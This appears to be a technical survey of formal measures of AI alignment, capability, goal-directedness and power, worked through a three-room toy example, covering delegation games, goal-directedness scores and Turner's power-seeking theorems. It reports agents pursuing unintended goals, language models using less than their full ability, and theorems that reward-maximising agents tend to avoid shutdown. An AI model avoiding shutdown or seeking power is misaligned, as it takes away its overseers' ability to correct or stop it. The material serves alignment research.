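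Both distances take two reward functions as inputs. Gleave and colleagues concede that the true one is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing several learned reward functions and trusting the largest cluster, although reward functions learned by methods that share a flaw would also cluster. The distances are even harder to apply to a goal that a trained network has acquired, because the network doesn't contain a reward function to enter into either formula. The CoinRun agents were trained on a reward for reaching the coin, as their designers intended. The distance between the training reward and the intended reward was therefore 0, but the agents still ran past the coin.

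### Delegation games

Sourbut and colleagues measure capability as well as alignment, so that each can vary while the other stays fixed. In their delegation games, each person (a principal) has a machine agent that acts for them, and the agents' joint choices determine everyone's payoff. A utility function, the counterpart of a reward function in game theory, assigns each player a number for every outcome. They set five requirements for their measures:

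1. Any level of alignment can occur with any level of capability, for individuals and for groups.
2. Two players are perfectly aligned only if their preferences are identical, and perfectly misaligned only if they are opposite. A group is perfectly aligned only if all its members have identical preferences.
3. Maximally capable agents achieve the highest total welfare for themselves. If each also shares its principal's preferences, the principals achieve theirs.
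4. In a perfectly aligned group, everyone can have their favourite outcome at once.
5. Rewriting the payoffs without changing anyone's preferences leaves the measures unchanged.

The third requirement, that aligned and capable agents maximise the principals' total welfare, holds only if the agents' payoffs weigh the parties in the same proportions as the principals' payoffs do. Otherwise the agents reach an outcome in which no principal could gain without another losing, but total welfare may be below the maximum.

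To measure individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues subtract a constant such as the average from each utility function and divide by its size, which leaves û for the principal and u for the agent. Alignment is then 1 − ½‖û − u‖, which runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones. Individual capability is the share of what was attainable that the agent actually attained:

(payoff received − worst available payoff) / (best available payoff − worst available payoff).

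This measure uses the agent's own payoffs, so an agent that expertly pursues the wrong goal scores 1. The table applies both measures to the three rooms, leaving out delays and counting the shut door as the agent's failure.

| Agent | Alignment | Capability | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants C, door opens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wants C, door shut | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wants B, door opens | 0.007 | 1 | 0 |
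| Wants B, door shut | 0.007 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The weak agent shares its principal's objective and delivers 0.4, the most it can reach. The capable agent could deliver 1, but it pursues B and delivers 0, so its principal would have been better off if the door had stayed shut.

The capability scores in the table depend on whether the analyst treats the shut door as part of the building. If so, the weak agent has only one option and takes it, so its capability is 1. Its alignment is also 1, whichever room it wants, because there is only one possible outcome and so no room for disagreement. Sourbut and colleagues considered measuring capability by counting an agent's available strategies, but decided against it because having fewer options can help a player. For example, a player that commits itself in advance can make its opponent back down. Their measure therefore describes how well an agent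 chooses among its options, but not how much those options allow it to achieve.

Two further measures, collective alignment and collective capability, cover groups. In one example, two self-driving cars each get 6 from the motorway and 2 from the beach road, but if both choose the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. If they split up, the average is 4. The ideal average is 6, but this is impossible because it would require each car to have the motorway to itself. Collective alignment measures how far each player's preferences are from those of an imaginary player who cares only about total welfare. It comes to 0.35 here if one measures size by the root of the summed squares. Collective capability measures how much of the gap between 3 and 4 the cars close, assuming that each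 plays perfectly for itself.

*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) defines a group's misalignment as the probability that two randomly chosen agents in it have conflicting goals. In a group of four where two agents want B and two want a conflicting goal C, the misalignment is two thirds. This definition takes the agents' goals as given and does not measure their capability.

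The main theorem about delegation games limits how far the principals' average welfare falls below its maximum. With n principals, the shortfall is at most

(4K/n) Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − IAᵢ) + r[(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀)] + a remainder.

The first term accounts for misalignment, where IAᵢ is the alignment of agent i with its principal, m̂ᵢ measures that principal's stake, and K is a constant that depends on how size is measured. The bracket accounts for the agents' own losses. The agents' average welfare is w* at best, w₀ in the worst equilibrium of perfectly rational play, and w_ε in the worst equilibrium at their actual level of skill. CC is their collective capability, and r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. The remainder is zero when the agents and principals give the parties the same relative weights. A companion result limits the gap between ideal and achievable welfare to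 a multiple of one minus collective alignment.

For the agent that wants B, with K set to 1, the limit falls from 3.4 with the door shut to 2.8 with it open, while the actual loss rises from 0.6 to 1. Both limits exceed the whole range of payoffs, so they rule nothing out. The theorem is informative, and supports the idea that more capable agents are better for their principals, only when alignment is already high.

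Sourbut and colleagues also tested the measures in simulation. They varied one measure while holding the other three at 0.9, and generated 25 random games with about ten outcomes each for every value they tried. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. They judge alignment more important than capability in these small games, where coordinating is easy, partly because low collective alignment caps the principals' welfare even when everything else is ideal. Welfare still depended on each measure in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, though the limits became looser. In another experiment, they estimated the measures from samples of play in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because judging how well an agent did requires knowing what else it could have achieved, and samples of a consistently weak agent's play may never include that. However,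 alignment was easy to estimate because the samples included the agents' payoffs as well as their moves, and an observer of a trained network does not have those payoffs.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from behaviour instead. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that one may attribute goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps predict what it does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), takes a candidate utility function and constructs a family of policies, one for each level of success at it. Each policy achieves its level and is otherwise as random as possible. In an MDP these are the Boltzmann-rational policies from the previous section, and β sets the level. The score is how much better the best-fitting member of the family predicts the agent's choices than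 a uniform guess does:

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(choice) − log(1/number of options))].

Suppose a mouse can move left or right and sees cheese on one side. If it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it always does, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Fitting β allows for limited skill, so an imperfect agent can still count as having a goal. In a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell towards 0 as they made an agent's moves more random. It also fell when they made the goal easier to reach, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying.

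The measure does not completely separate objective from capability. An agent scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect, so an agent that can't open the right-hand door scores 0 for every goal that concerns only rooms B and C, whatever its objective. The measure also gives an agent that perfectly minimises a utility function the same score as one that perfectly maximises it. In the three rooms, the capable agent that goes to B and the one that goes to C both score 1.39 for the principal's utility function, the maximum for two choices. This is another form of the pair of opposites in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give a negative sign to the scores of agents that do worse than random, which would separate these two.

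The score also depends on which goals the analyst considers. Any agent that acts predictably gets the highest score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes, so the candidate goals have to concern something other than the actions. If the analyst leaves out the goal the agent pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

### CoinRun as a test case

Since 2021, the CoinRun experiment has been the standard example of an agent that keeps its skill while pursuing an unintended goal. In the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" would have had equal goal-directedness scores. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, only "reach the end" still predicted the agents' behavior.

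MacDermott and colleagues cite this work when they suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might keep predicting behaviour after such changes. They leave the idea for later research. Such a test would have revealed the problem in CoinRun, but only if someone had thought to move the coin.

### Language models that do less than they can

With language models, the people running a test usually know which goal they assigned and want to know whether a model pursues it as well as it could. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures, including MEG, mix this up with ability. They compare a model's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its capabilities:

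(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result).

If the assigned goal is room C, the agent that pursues C but can't open the right-hand door scores 1, because it does as well as it can. The capable agent that goes to B scores −0.82, since random choices would earn 0.45 on average. These scores depend on correctly estimating what each agent can do. Someone who wrongly believed that the weak agent could open the door would give it −0.09, slightly worse than random. A weak agent whose objective is B would also score 1, because it too goes to A.

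Everitt and colleagues estimated capability by breaking tasks into parts. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three to five whose heights it could measure only with some error. Measuring a block repeatedly gives a better estimate of its height. The researchers first tested how accurately each model measured a single block when that was its whole task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the larger task, and compared the simulated towers with the ones it built.

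They tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then took only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full capabilities. A model's ability was only loosely related to how fully it used that ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores mainly serve to demonstrate the method.

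The method assumes that a model tries harder on the small tasks than on the large one. A model that held back on both would appear less capable than it is, and therefore more committed to the goal. The score also measures only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, in which case a model that skips measurements may be pursuing another goal effectively.

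In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to control for ability by changing a task without making it harder. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It chose worse moves in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so its errors varied with the difficulty of the task rather than the layout of a particular grid.

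Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. In grids without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It may have learned that keys are usually worth having, or it may have treated a key in the description as part of the task, and its behaviour fits both explanations.

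Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, to recover where the model represented itself and the goal. The recovered maps were coarse, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with them. This kind of evidence could distinguish a wrong belief from a wrong goal. A model that moves away from the goal may be moving toward the place where its own map puts the goal, in which case the fault lies in its perception. However, the probes recover what the model represents about the grid, and a model can represent a location without pursuing it.

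### Capability for more than one goal

All of these measures score capability on a single goal, whether it is the agent's own or an assigned one. In a delegation game, an agent that is already in room A, the room it values most, has a capability of 1. So does an agent in the hall that then enters its favourite room. If their goals changed, the first agent could not act on its new goal, while the second might still be able to choose a different room, but neither score reflects this difference.

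Measures of alignment have a similar gap. In the STARC calculation, the agent that wants B and the agent that wants C each get 0.225 for going right at the start. They agree completely about the hall, but this hardly affects the distance between them because their disagreement over the rooms is much larger. Someone who wants to know whether the two agents will compete for the hall needs the 0.225 separately.

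Goal-directedness scores don't measure how useful a state is as a means to other goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a final outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for goals about the intermediate state as for goals about the outcome. For example, an agent that goes right into a hall in order to reach C scores at least as high for the goal of being in the hall as for the goal of being in C, so we can't tell from the score whether it values the hall for itself. Measuring the hall's value as a means requires calculating what an agent could attain from it under many different goals, including ones that no agent in the building has.

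## Three definitions of power, worked on the same example

Researchers have defined power in at least three ways that can be calculated exactly. One averages the reward an agent could get under many reward functions, another counts the outcomes it can bring about, and the third adds up its chances of reaching different goals. All three rank the positions in the three-room example in the same order, but their results differ when the example includes chance or mistakes, or describes the building differently.

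### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a state's optimal value, averaged over many reward functions. In the calculations below, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. This includes the start and the hall, which carried no reward in earlier sections. The chance that k draws all fall below x is x^k, so the largest is k/(k + 1) on average, which is 1/2 for one draw, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three.

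Average optimal value has two defects as a measure of power. It grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In room A it is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, although the agent has no more choice in the second case. It also includes the reward the agent gets for being where it already is, over which it has no control. Turner and colleagues correct both:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

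The POWER of state s is the optimal value of s minus the reward of s itself, averaged over reward functions and multiplied by (1 − γ)/γ. After the subtraction, the rewards from the remaining steps have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on. These weights sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes them sum to 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent would collect from the next step on, with earlier steps counting for more.

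In room A, the agent collects R(A) at every step, so POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. In the hall, it picks the better of B and C and stays there, so POWER is 2/3 for every γ. At the start, it gets the larger of

R(A) and (1 − γ)R(hall) + γ × max(R(B), R(C)).

The average of this is 2/3 + γ²/12. It is 0.73 when γ is 0.9 and approaches 3/4, the expected value of the best of three rooms, as γ approaches 1.

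The start thus has more POWER than any other position, and either first move reduces the agent's POWER. Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. Going right seeks more POWER than going left because the hall has POWER 2/3 and room A has 1/2. They also prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A move that a far-sighted agent can immediately undo therefore reduces its POWER very little, if at all.

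### POWER when the agent is not optimal

This definition describes a position rather than an agent, because it assumes that whoever occupies the position follows the best policy. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy has you choose the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. For agents with limited knowledge or skill, they introduce a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns the policy this agent would follow. For γ below 1, the definition becomes

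POWER_pol(s, γ) = (1 − γ) × E[V_pol(s′, γ)].

Here V_pol is the value the agent actually obtains from the next state s′. The average is also over the agent's choice of action and over chance. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is the original POWER.

Their illustration is an environment with an extremely large number of actions. The start leads to two junctions. At the first, half the actions lead to room 1 and half to room 2. At the second, one action leads to room 3, one to room 4 and all the others to room 5. As γ approaches 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2 at the start. An agent that has learned everything except the two rare actions can choose among rooms 1, 2 and 5, which gives it a POWER of 3/4. An optimal agent can choose among all five rooms and has a POWER of 5/6. Which junction has more POWER also depends on what the agent has learned. The optimal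 agent has more at the second (3/4 against 2/3), while the agent that hasn't learned the rare actions has more at the first (2/3 against 1/2).

Two agents in the same state can therefore have different power. An agent that cannot open the right-hand door goes left under every reward function, so its POWER at the start is 1/2, the same as in room A. If somebody carried it into the hall, its POWER would rise to 2/3. Moving the agent that can open the door into the hall would lower its POWER from 0.73 to 0.67 when γ = 0.9.

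This version of POWER measures capability without assuming a particular goal, unlike the single-goal scores in the previous section. But it depends on pol, which is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Behaviour does not reveal the planner, so it does not reveal this kind of POWER either. Under the four earlier explanations of an agent that goes left into A, POWER at the start approaches different values as γ approaches 1. It approaches 3/4 if the agent maximises reward perfectly, 1/2 if it never learned to open the right-hand door, 1/4 if it minimises reward perfectly, and 1/2 if it behaves this way whatever its reward. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with values from 1/4 to 3/4. To find the true value, researchers would have to give the agent many goals and see how well it did on each. They can try this with a language model by changing the prompt, provided that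 the model tries equally hard every time.

### Empowerment

An older measure uses no rewards or goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated an agent's actions as messages sent through a channel, like speech through a telephone line, with the later state of the world as what arrives at the other end. An agent has a lot of control if somebody who saw only that later state could tell a great deal about what the agent had done. Over n steps from state s,

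empowerment(s) = max over p of I(a₁, …, aₙ; sₙ).

Here p assigns a probability to each sequence of n actions, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that the final state sₙ reveals about the sequence. The maximum over p is the channel's capacity. The distribution p is used only to score the state. An agent seeking empowerment would act with different probabilities, as Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction to the measure, *Empowerment* (2013), points out.

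If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. In room A the agent can reach only one state, so its empowerment is 0 bits. From the hall it can reach two rooms, which gives 1 bit. From the start it can reach three rooms in two steps, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An agent that cannot open the right-hand door has 0 bits of empowerment at the start.

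The two measures scale differently with the number of rooms. An agent that can choose among ten final rooms has 3.3 bits of empowerment and, as γ approaches 1, a POWER of 0.91. With a thousand rooms, these become 10 bits and 0.999. The extra rooms add little to POWER because the best of ten random rewards is already close to the maximum.

Empowerment can also account for mistaken beliefs. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, calculated from the effects the agent believes they have. At the start, an agent that never learned that the right-hand door opens has 1.58 bits of objective empowerment and 0 bits of subjective empowerment. If the door is jammed and the agent knows it, both are 0. The distinction separates a lack of knowledge from a lack of opportunity, but it does not cover an agent that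 knows its options and chooses badly among them.

Turner and colleagues object that the analyst has to choose n, and that this choice doesn't account for how far-sighted the agent is. Over one step, the start and the hall both have 1 bit of empowerment. They also describe cases where they find empowerment counterintuitive, including one where it depends on whether n is odd or even. Suppose a lobby has two side rooms, and the only way out of each is back into the lobby. An agent that starts in the lobby can be in either side room after an odd number of steps, but must be in the lobby after an even number. The lobby's empowerment therefore alternates between 1 bit and 0 bits, however large n becomes. Its POWER, by contrast, converges to 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

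The other case concerns control over the route as well as the final room. An entrance leads to two corridors, which lead to two rooms. In one building, each corridor leads to its own room. In another, each corridor leads to both rooms, so the agent can choose the corridor and the room independently. Empowerment at the entrance is 1 bit in both buildings for every n, because the agent has two possible positions after n steps. With γ at 0.5, POWER is 0.62 in the first building and 0.67 in the second.

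Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by counting whole sequences of states instead of only the last one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of this kind, which gives the two buildings 1 bit and 2 bits. This version also lets each action depend on what has happened so far, whereas the original definition fixes all the actions in advance. Suppose a coin toss decided whether to swap the handles of doors B and C just before the agent reached the hall. The original definition would give the start 1 bit over two steps, since no advance plan could choose between B and C. The newer version gives it 1.58 bits, because an agent that can see the handles can still choose any of the three rooms. The disagreements in Turner and colleagues' examples therefore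 count against the original formula more than against measuring power by information.

More fundamentally, empowerment counts any distinguishable effect, whether or not anyone could want it, and assumes that the agent can use all its options perfectly.

### Goal-attainment power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. In their own measure of people's power, a goal is a set of states that the person would like the world to be in. The 2026 version defines a person's capability C for goal g in state s as

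- 1 if s already satisfies g,
- 0 if s is a final state that doesn't satisfy g,
- γ × E[C(next state)] otherwise.

C is thus the probability that the person reaches the goal when they try to, reduced by a factor γ for every step of delay. The person's power is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain and without delay has log₂ k bits.

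Suppose there are three goals, ending up in room A, room B or room C, and γ is close to 1. A person in room A can attain one goal and has 0 bits, a person in the hall can attain either of two and has 1 bit, and a person at the start can attain any of the three and has 1.58 bits. With the right-hand door shut, the person at the start has 0 bits. These figures all match those for empowerment. The 2026 version requires every state to belong to some goal, so being at the start or in the hall would also count as a goal. This raises the hall to 1.58 bits and the start to 2.32 bits, and leaves room A at 0.

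Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from conditions that they think a measure of power should meet:

| Condition | What it adds to the formula |
|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to. More capability means more power. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect how they compare, and unattainable goals count for nothing. | A sum over goals |
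| Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. | Each term grows faster than C |
| Delaying all goals equally leaves comparisons unchanged. | Each term is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| Power in two unconnected situations adds up. | The logarithm |

The conditions on C do not fully determine its formula, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest one available. They suggest setting ζ to 2. With k mutually exclusive goals, power then ranges from −log₂ k, when the outcome is pure chance, to log₂ k, when the person completely determines it.

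The second condition, reliability preference, is the most open to dispute. Suppose a person ends up in B nine times out of ten and in C otherwise, whatever they do. With ζ at 2, their power is log₂(0.81 + 0.01), or −0.29 bits. With even odds, it would be −1 bit. The person has no influence in either case, and empowerment is 0 in both. Goal-attainment power therefore combines control with predictability. Predictability helps people plan, but a system that maximised this measure could raise it by making one outcome more certain without giving anyone a choice.

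### How human error enters

Each C depends on a model of what the person would do if they had that goal, and the model can include the person's mistakes. If a person in the hall opens the wrong door 10% of the time, their capability for each of the two goals is 0.9, and their power falls from 1 bit to 0.70 bits. POWER for a non-optimal agent also falls, from 0.67 to 0.63. Empowerment stays at 1 bit because the doors still work.

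The effect is greater when there are many options. Suppose a person chooses among k options that each satisfy a different goal, and picks the right one with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where β measures how reliably they choose. Heitzig and Potham show that power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β at 3 and ζ at 2, power peaks at 2.4 bits with 19 options. With 100 options, the person picks the right one only 17% of the time and power drops to 1.5 bits, while empowerment rises from 4.2 bits to 6.6.

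In the 2025 version's model of human choice, a person follows habits and social norms part of the time and otherwise makes a noisy choice based on how promising each action looks. They judge this using their beliefs about what other people will do, and they assume that the AI system will take the worst action it hasn't promised to avoid. The AI system then calculates how often such a person would actually reach each goal, given its own policy. A promise can increase a person's power even if the system would have acted the same way without it, because the person can now plan on that behavior.

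Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing what people want, partly because behaviour does not determine it. But they still need a planner, a rule for how a person would act under each possible goal, and behaviour does not determine that either. The planner has to rest on assumptions about human error, and a wrong assumption would directly distort the measured power.

### Adding up power across people

To combine several people's power, the 2026 version uses

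P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI(s)),

where the sum runs over people and ξ (xi) is a positive number. A person with little power contributes a large term, and one with enormous power contributes almost nothing. Two of the conditions behind this form are that adding an all-powerful person to the group changes nothing, and that shifting power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one increases the total. The same form penalises uneven power over time and uncertainty about future power, each with a parameter of its own. Here the conditions would equally allow indifference or even a preference for unevenness, and Heitzig and Potham choose aversion.

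With ξ at 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined power of 0. If one of them loses their only choice, that person's term rises from 1/2 to 1, and no gain by the other can bring the total back to 0. This protection is weaker in larger groups. With three people, the total increases if one loses their only choice while the other two each go from 1 bit to more than 2. In general, gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 others who start with 1 bit each cannot offset the loss of one person's last bit. Extending that protection to cover gains by everyone else on Earth would require a ξ of about 33, and the total would then depend almost entirely on the power of the least powerful people.

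### Certain outcomes and coin tosses

Heitzig and Potham illustrate reliability preference by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. In the hall, the certain outcomes are rooms B and C. For the coin tosses, suppose each door leads to one of two rooms with even odds, and the doors share no rooms. The table adds a case in which both doors lead to B or C with even odds. For each final room, there is a goal of ending up in it. ζ is 2, γ is close to 1 for goal-attainment power, and rewards are independent and uniform as before.

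| Situation | POWER | Empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certain room, no choice | 0.50 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Two certain rooms | 0.67 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Two coin tosses between different pairs of rooms | 0.62 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Two coin tosses between the same two rooms | 0.50 | 0 bits | −1 bit |

Empowerment is the same for the two certain rooms and the two separate coin tosses, because the final room shows which door the agent took. POWER falls slightly with the coin tosses, because the agent can choose only between two averages. Goal-attainment power falls to 0 bits, the same as for a person with no choice, because four goals at a capability of 1/2 contribute 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

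This last result depends on the goal set. If a person cared only about which pair of rooms they ended up in, each door would satisfy one goal for certain, and the separate coin tosses would give 1 bit. With ζ at 1, the tosses would give 1 bit even with single rooms as goals. Heitzig and Potham prove that when a perfectly rational person makes a single choice and each outcome is a goal, goal-attainment power with ζ at 1 is never below empowerment. For larger ζ, it is never below a version of empowerment that subtracts ζ − 1 times the uncertainty left after the choice. These bounds are not guaranteed if the person makes mistakes.

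### Whose goals, and which differences count

POWER also depends on the choice of reward functions. Suppose each reward function gives 1 to one of the three final rooms and 0 to everything else. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the POWER of room A is the probability that A has the reward, and the POWER of the hall is the probability that B or C has it. If more than half of the reward functions favour A, room A has more POWER than the hall. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that one can give even an inescapable final state the maximum POWER by choosing rewards that favour it. They address this with theorems about what happens when the rewards are swapped among the states.

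POWER depends just as much on how the analyst describes the states, even when the building stays the same. Suppose room A contains a dial with ten positions, which the agent can set in a single step. If the state includes only which room the agent is in, the POWER of A is 1/2. If the state also includes the dial's position, and each position gets an independent reward, the POWER of A is 10/11, which is higher than the hall's 2/3.

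Empowerment has the same weakness. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit by specifying a sensor, which selects the parts of the state that the agent seeks to control. Room A has 3.3 bits of empowerment if the sensor reads the dial, and 0 if it reads only the room. Heitzig and Potham recognise a similar problem with goal sets, where one kind of goal may come in many more variants than another. They consider making every state of the model a goal, so that nobody has to pick goals separately. But someone would still have to choose how to describe the states, and the dial's ten positions would again count separately.

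One critic put an extreme version of this objection to Turner. In the critic's example, the state includes a log of every action the agent has taken. The log affects nothing else in the environment. Because it only grows, the agent can never return to an earlier state, and the states form a tree. If the agent has the same number of actions everywhere, every state has the same number of branches. With independent rewards for each state, POWER is then the same in all of them. In the three rooms, this would happen if the agent always had two buttons, even if neither did anything in room A. Without the log, A leads only to itself. With the log, each button press in A leads to a new state with its own reward, so A has as much POWER as the hall. The critic thought that very complex physical environments might plausibly have this structure even without a log. The critic argued that adding a harmless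 log surely cannot determine whether agents with different goals have reasons to seek the same things.

Turner accepted the mathematics and agreed that most reward functions on the enlarged states favour no particular kind of action. He replied that each original reward function ignores the log and gives the same reward to every copy of room A, so the original functions do not become independent rewards on the tree. Carrying them over with the same reward for every copy of a room leaves every optimal policy and every conclusion about behaviour unchanged. Independent rewards on the tree describe a different population of agents, many of which are rewarded according to the exact sequence of buttons they have pressed. Such rewards can make any sequence of actions optimal, so it is unsurprising that they produce no common tendency.

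The critic answered that the log is not so special, since a security camera's recording could serve the same purpose. Turner replied that a camera is part of the world, so a destroyed agent can no longer affect what it records, whereas the imagined log keeps recording the agent's choices even then. The critic countered that the agent might instead lose control of everything except a small box still in the camera's view. The critic also proposed weighting reward functions by how likely people are to meet an AI system that pursues them, with simpler functions counting for more. Turner said that POWER could use such weights, but doubted that they would have the effect the critic wanted, because many simple reward functions refer to the log.

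Turner's reply keeps the calculation valid for the three rooms, but it also shows that using independent rewards for A, B and C means assuming that agents care which room they are in and do not care about the dial or the history of button presses. That assumption is reasonable for a robot built to deliver parcels to rooms. For a trained network whose goals nobody has identified, it is a guess, and the formula's result can be no better founded than that guess.

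## Theorems on when agents with different objectives seek power

POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged, so a claim that agents generally seek power requires a way to compare goals that does not depend on that choice. Turner and colleagues start from a single reward function and ask what the agent would do if the states exchanged their rewards. The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions that such exchanges can produce.

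### Six arrangements of three rewards

Suppose the three rooms carry rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0, the start and the hall carry none, and γ is 0.9. There are six ways to assign the rewards to the rooms.

| Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | First move | Final room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | left | A |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | left | A |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | right | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | right | B |
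| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | right | C |
| 0 | 0.4 | 1 | right | C |

The agent goes right in four of the six arrangements. It goes left only in the two where A has the highest reward, and in either of those, swapping A's reward with B's or C's makes it go right. The count is the same for any three distinct rewards, as long as the agent is far-sighted enough to accept the extra step through the hall. With rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, for example, γ must exceed 0.95. A short-sighted agent may go left more often. With the rewards in the table and γ at 0.3, it goes right only when A is worth nothing, which is true in two of the six arrangements.

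The full orbit also includes exchanges involving the start and the hall. Two non-zero rewards can be placed in five states in 20 ways. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward goes right in 12 of these, goes left in 6 and is indifferent in 2, so the ratio of right to left is still two to one.

Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many members favour it as favour the opposite. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because an even split also qualifies. They define orbits for probability distributions over reward functions in the same way. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, exchanging states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, and the result becomes an ordinary statement about probability. A far-sighted agent with such rewards goes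 right with probability about 2/3.

### What the theorems require

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions available in the same state, where the first offers a copy of everything the second offers. This means that some exchange of pairs of states turns every course of events that can follow the second action into one that can follow the first. If the agent cannot return to its present state after the second action, the first leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions. If the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of them now, the first is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions. Both results hold for every discount factor. If the first action offers something extra that would be the best choice under some reward function, the opposite claims are false.

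The copy has to match step for step, and the three rooms fail this condition because A is one step from the start while B and C are two. If the builders add a passage between the left-hand door and A, then swapping the passage with the hall, and A with B, turns the route to A into the route to B. The proposition then applies, and the agent goes right in four of the six arrangements for any γ above 0.

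Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem of timing by considering only agents that maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited future. For such an agent, only the long-run pattern matters, meaning the share of its time that it eventually spends in each state. In the three rooms it can spend all its time in A, all in B or all in C. The theorem compares two sets of these patterns. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and any other pattern that could be uniquely best shares no states with the patterns in either set, then for most distributions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal pattern. The theorem covers the original building because the patterns for B and C include a copy of the pattern for A, and there are no other patterns.

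Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which an agent can stay for ever. If the agent can also reach another such state, then for most reward functions it does at least as well by ending up somewhere other than the given state. If it can reach a third, the reverse claim is false. Models usually represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave, so an agent must avoid it to end up anywhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that in many such situations, agents that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, a player next to a ghost can die at once or go on to thousands of other endings. Going on is better under most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's score.

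Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* has a smaller example from noughts and crosses. One of the agent's moves continues the game and can lead to five other final positions, while each of the remaining moves ends the game immediately. If each final position has a random reward and the agent is far-sighted, the move that continues the game is best for 50% of reward functions, and each of the others is best for 10%.

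The corollary also applies to a final state that people want the agent to reach. Room C is also a state that the agent cannot leave, and in four of the six arrangements the agent ends up somewhere else. The agent avoids shutdown and usually misses the room its builders prefer because each is only one of several possible final states.

### When more options mean a detour

The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues show this with an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

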